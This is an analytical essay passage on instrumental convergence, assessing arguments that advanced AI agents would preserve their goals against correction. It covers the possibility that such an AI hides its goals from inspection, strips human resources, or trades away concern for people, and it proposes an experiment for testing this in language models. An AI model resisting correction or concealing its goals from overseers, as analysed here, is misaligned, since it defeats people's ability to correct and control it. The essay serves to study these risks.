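Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that we can find the direction of the incentive without drawing goals at random. If a goal takes time to achieve and the agent sees nothing to gain from correction, the possibility that people will intervene lowers the agent's expected success, whatever the goal is. But he concedes that knowing the direction of the incentive without its size doesn't give us a prediction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also treat the exact force of convergence arguments as still under investigation. They add that an AI might want power without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction, much as states seek power without wiping out every competitor.

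### Keeping a goal rather than what?

To say that keeping a goal is useful, we have to say what we are comparing it with. Sharadin makes this point about actions in general in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The natural definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but it is surprisingly hard to say what that likelihood should be compared with.

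One of his examples is an academic called Artie who wants tenure. Publishing regularly would give Artie a 95% chance, publishing occasionally 75%, and not publishing 0.1%. Artie is 88% likely to publish regularly, 10% likely to publish occasionally and 2% likely not to publish, so the overall chance of tenure before Artie decides is about 91%. Publishing occasionally would harm Artie's prospects compared with that figure, but help them compared with not publishing.

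Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Occasional publishing promotes the goal of getting tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

Sharadin then applies this to the claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. The claim is plausible if the alternative is acquiring nothing, but such a reason is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between everything and nothing. A reason to prefer extreme amounts to a moderate amount would be alarming, but many goals don't provide one. For example, a person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million. Sharadin argues that the other main account of promotion, which is based on how closely the world fits the goal, doesn't support the claim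 either.

Sharadin's argument is about the pursuit of resources, but the same reasoning applies to keeping goals. For the chess robot, keeping the goal of winning at chess promotes that goal compared with switching to checkers. In the Alice game, keeping the original goal doesn't promote it compared with adopting a dislike of broken promises, because keeping it leads to 0 and changing it leads to 6. The current-goal test already has the form Sharadin recommends, because it compares keeping U1 with one specific proposal.

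The objection weakens the claim about resources more than the claim about goal preservation. An AI will rarely have to choose between having all the resources and having none, but an AI in development could easily have to choose between keeping its goal and letting someone replace it. Keeping the goal usually does promote it.

Sharadin's gum example suggests an exception for small goals. An agent that wanted one stick of gum and already has it loses nothing if somebody then changes its goals. Goal preservation matters most to agents with goals that always leave more to do, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

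### Does the analysis leave the risk arguments intact?

Miller and colleagues state in the abstract of their published paper that nothing in their analysis weakens arguments about the risks of advanced AI. They don't argue for this claim in the body of the paper, and it doesn't appear in the abstract of the earlier draft.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* defends a standard version of the risk argument. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Its conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. In this later paper, Häggström expects superintelligent agents to revise their final goals rarely or never, except in special situations involving other agents.

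The first premise strongly supports the statement in the abstract. If an AI is already out of human control, people have little to offer it or threaten it with, so it has no reason to adopt goals they would like. The argument also doesn't need the strong orthogonality thesis. It only requires that an AI with harmful goals could become dominant in our world, and a dominant AI is the kind that Miller and colleagues expect to keep its goals.

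#### What a little concern for people would achieve

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares model what such an AI would do. They divide the universe into regions. In each region, the agent can take actions that use or produce resources, and it can spend resources from one region in another. Its total utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions.

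Suppose an agent doesn't care about the region where people live, but taking resources from that region would let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Every optimal plan then provably takes resources from that region. The same is true for an agent that does care about the region, as long as the possible gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

In the toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. Suppose a 1 in the human region is worth 1 point and a 1 elsewhere is worth 3. By burning a 1 in the human region to make one elsewhere, the agent loses 1 point and gains 3, so it strips the human region even though it cares about it.

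Even under the exceptions, an AI that changes its goals to please people might give their welfare only a small weight. A small weight would protect them only if the AI had little to gain from their resources. A larger weight wouldn't lead it to leave them alone either. The agent in the toy example rearranges any region it cares about to suit its own preferences, so people would be safe only if those preferences were close to theirs.

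The model also predicts that agents will trade and cooperate only while they gain more that way than by force, so people would have the same reason as Alice to distrust a mere promise.

We can't use the model to predict whether the AI would make the change. The agent's utility function is fixed, and the agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in that universe can alter its goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognise that this separation makes it awkward to analyse aims such as self-preservation. Their theorems therefore assume that the agent pursues the same goal throughout, which is part of what goal-content integrity is meant to establish. If one of the exceptions applies, the theorems describe what the agent will do with its new goal.

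#### Where the statement goes too far

The story told by Miller and colleagues is evidence against their own statement. When the AI becomes strong enough to impose its will on humanity, it spares people whom a pure paperclip maximizer would turn into paperclips, because it really did change its goals. Humanity survives in the story because of an exception to goal preservation.

They mention another possible source of restraint. An AI that dominates the solar system may expect to meet similarly powerful agents elsewhere, and how it treats life on Earth could show them what its goals are. It might therefore be kinder than its own goals require. But this depends on what it wants those agents to believe, and an AI that wanted to look ruthless could decide to be harsher instead.

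An outcome like the one in the story requires that people verify the AI's goals before it can overpower them, and that it can't fool them. If the AI improves too quickly or hides its goals well, it will have no reason to change them.

The exceptions can also increase the risk. Goal preservation is usually a reason for worry because it would make a bad goal hard to correct, but it would also keep a good goal in place. Suppose designers succeed in giving an AI a final goal of human welfare. If a stronger AI threatens to harm people unless the first AI adopts some other goal, agreeing may pass the current-goal test. The first AI might also weaken its concern for people to win an ally, and then weaken it further in later bargains.

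The claim that a rational agent will try to preserve its goals is largely correct for an AI that soon has no rivals. It is wrong for an AI that people can still inspect and switch off, since such an AI may have good reason to adopt goals those people prefer. The exceptions also add a worry about an AI that starts with good goals, because it too may have reason to change them.

### Telling goal protection from habit

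These arguments concern agents that rank outcomes and foresee how a change would affect them. Present AI systems may or may not work this way. Clark calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as a bad outcome. He also cites a warning from Turner, who led the work behind well-known theorems about power-seeking, that trained systems don't necessarily pursue the reward used to train them.

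A language model that objects to having its values changed might be protecting them, or it might be repeating the kind of answer it learned in training. Both explanations predict the same reply, so asking the model whether it would mind can't distinguish them. Varying the consequences of the change would be more informative.

Suppose a model consistently chooses plans that result in more trees. Experimenters then offer it two changes, each of which would make it care less about trees. The first would lead to 100 fewer trees. If the model accepts the second, a sponsor will plant 1,000 extra trees, far more than the model would otherwise have saved.

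| What drives the model | First offer | Second offer |
|---|---|---|
| It judges changes by its present goals | Refuses | Accepts |
| It has a habit of defending its values | Refuses | Refuses |
| It has a habit of deferring to people | Accepts | Accepts |

The second offer is the kind the exceptions describe, and the test needs it to distinguish goal protection from a habit of refusing. The experimenters would also have to check that the model believes them, since a model that doubts the sponsor will plant the trees has good reason to refuse both offers. If refusing also required the model to give something up, they could see whether it gives up more when more trees are at stake, as an agent protecting its goal would.
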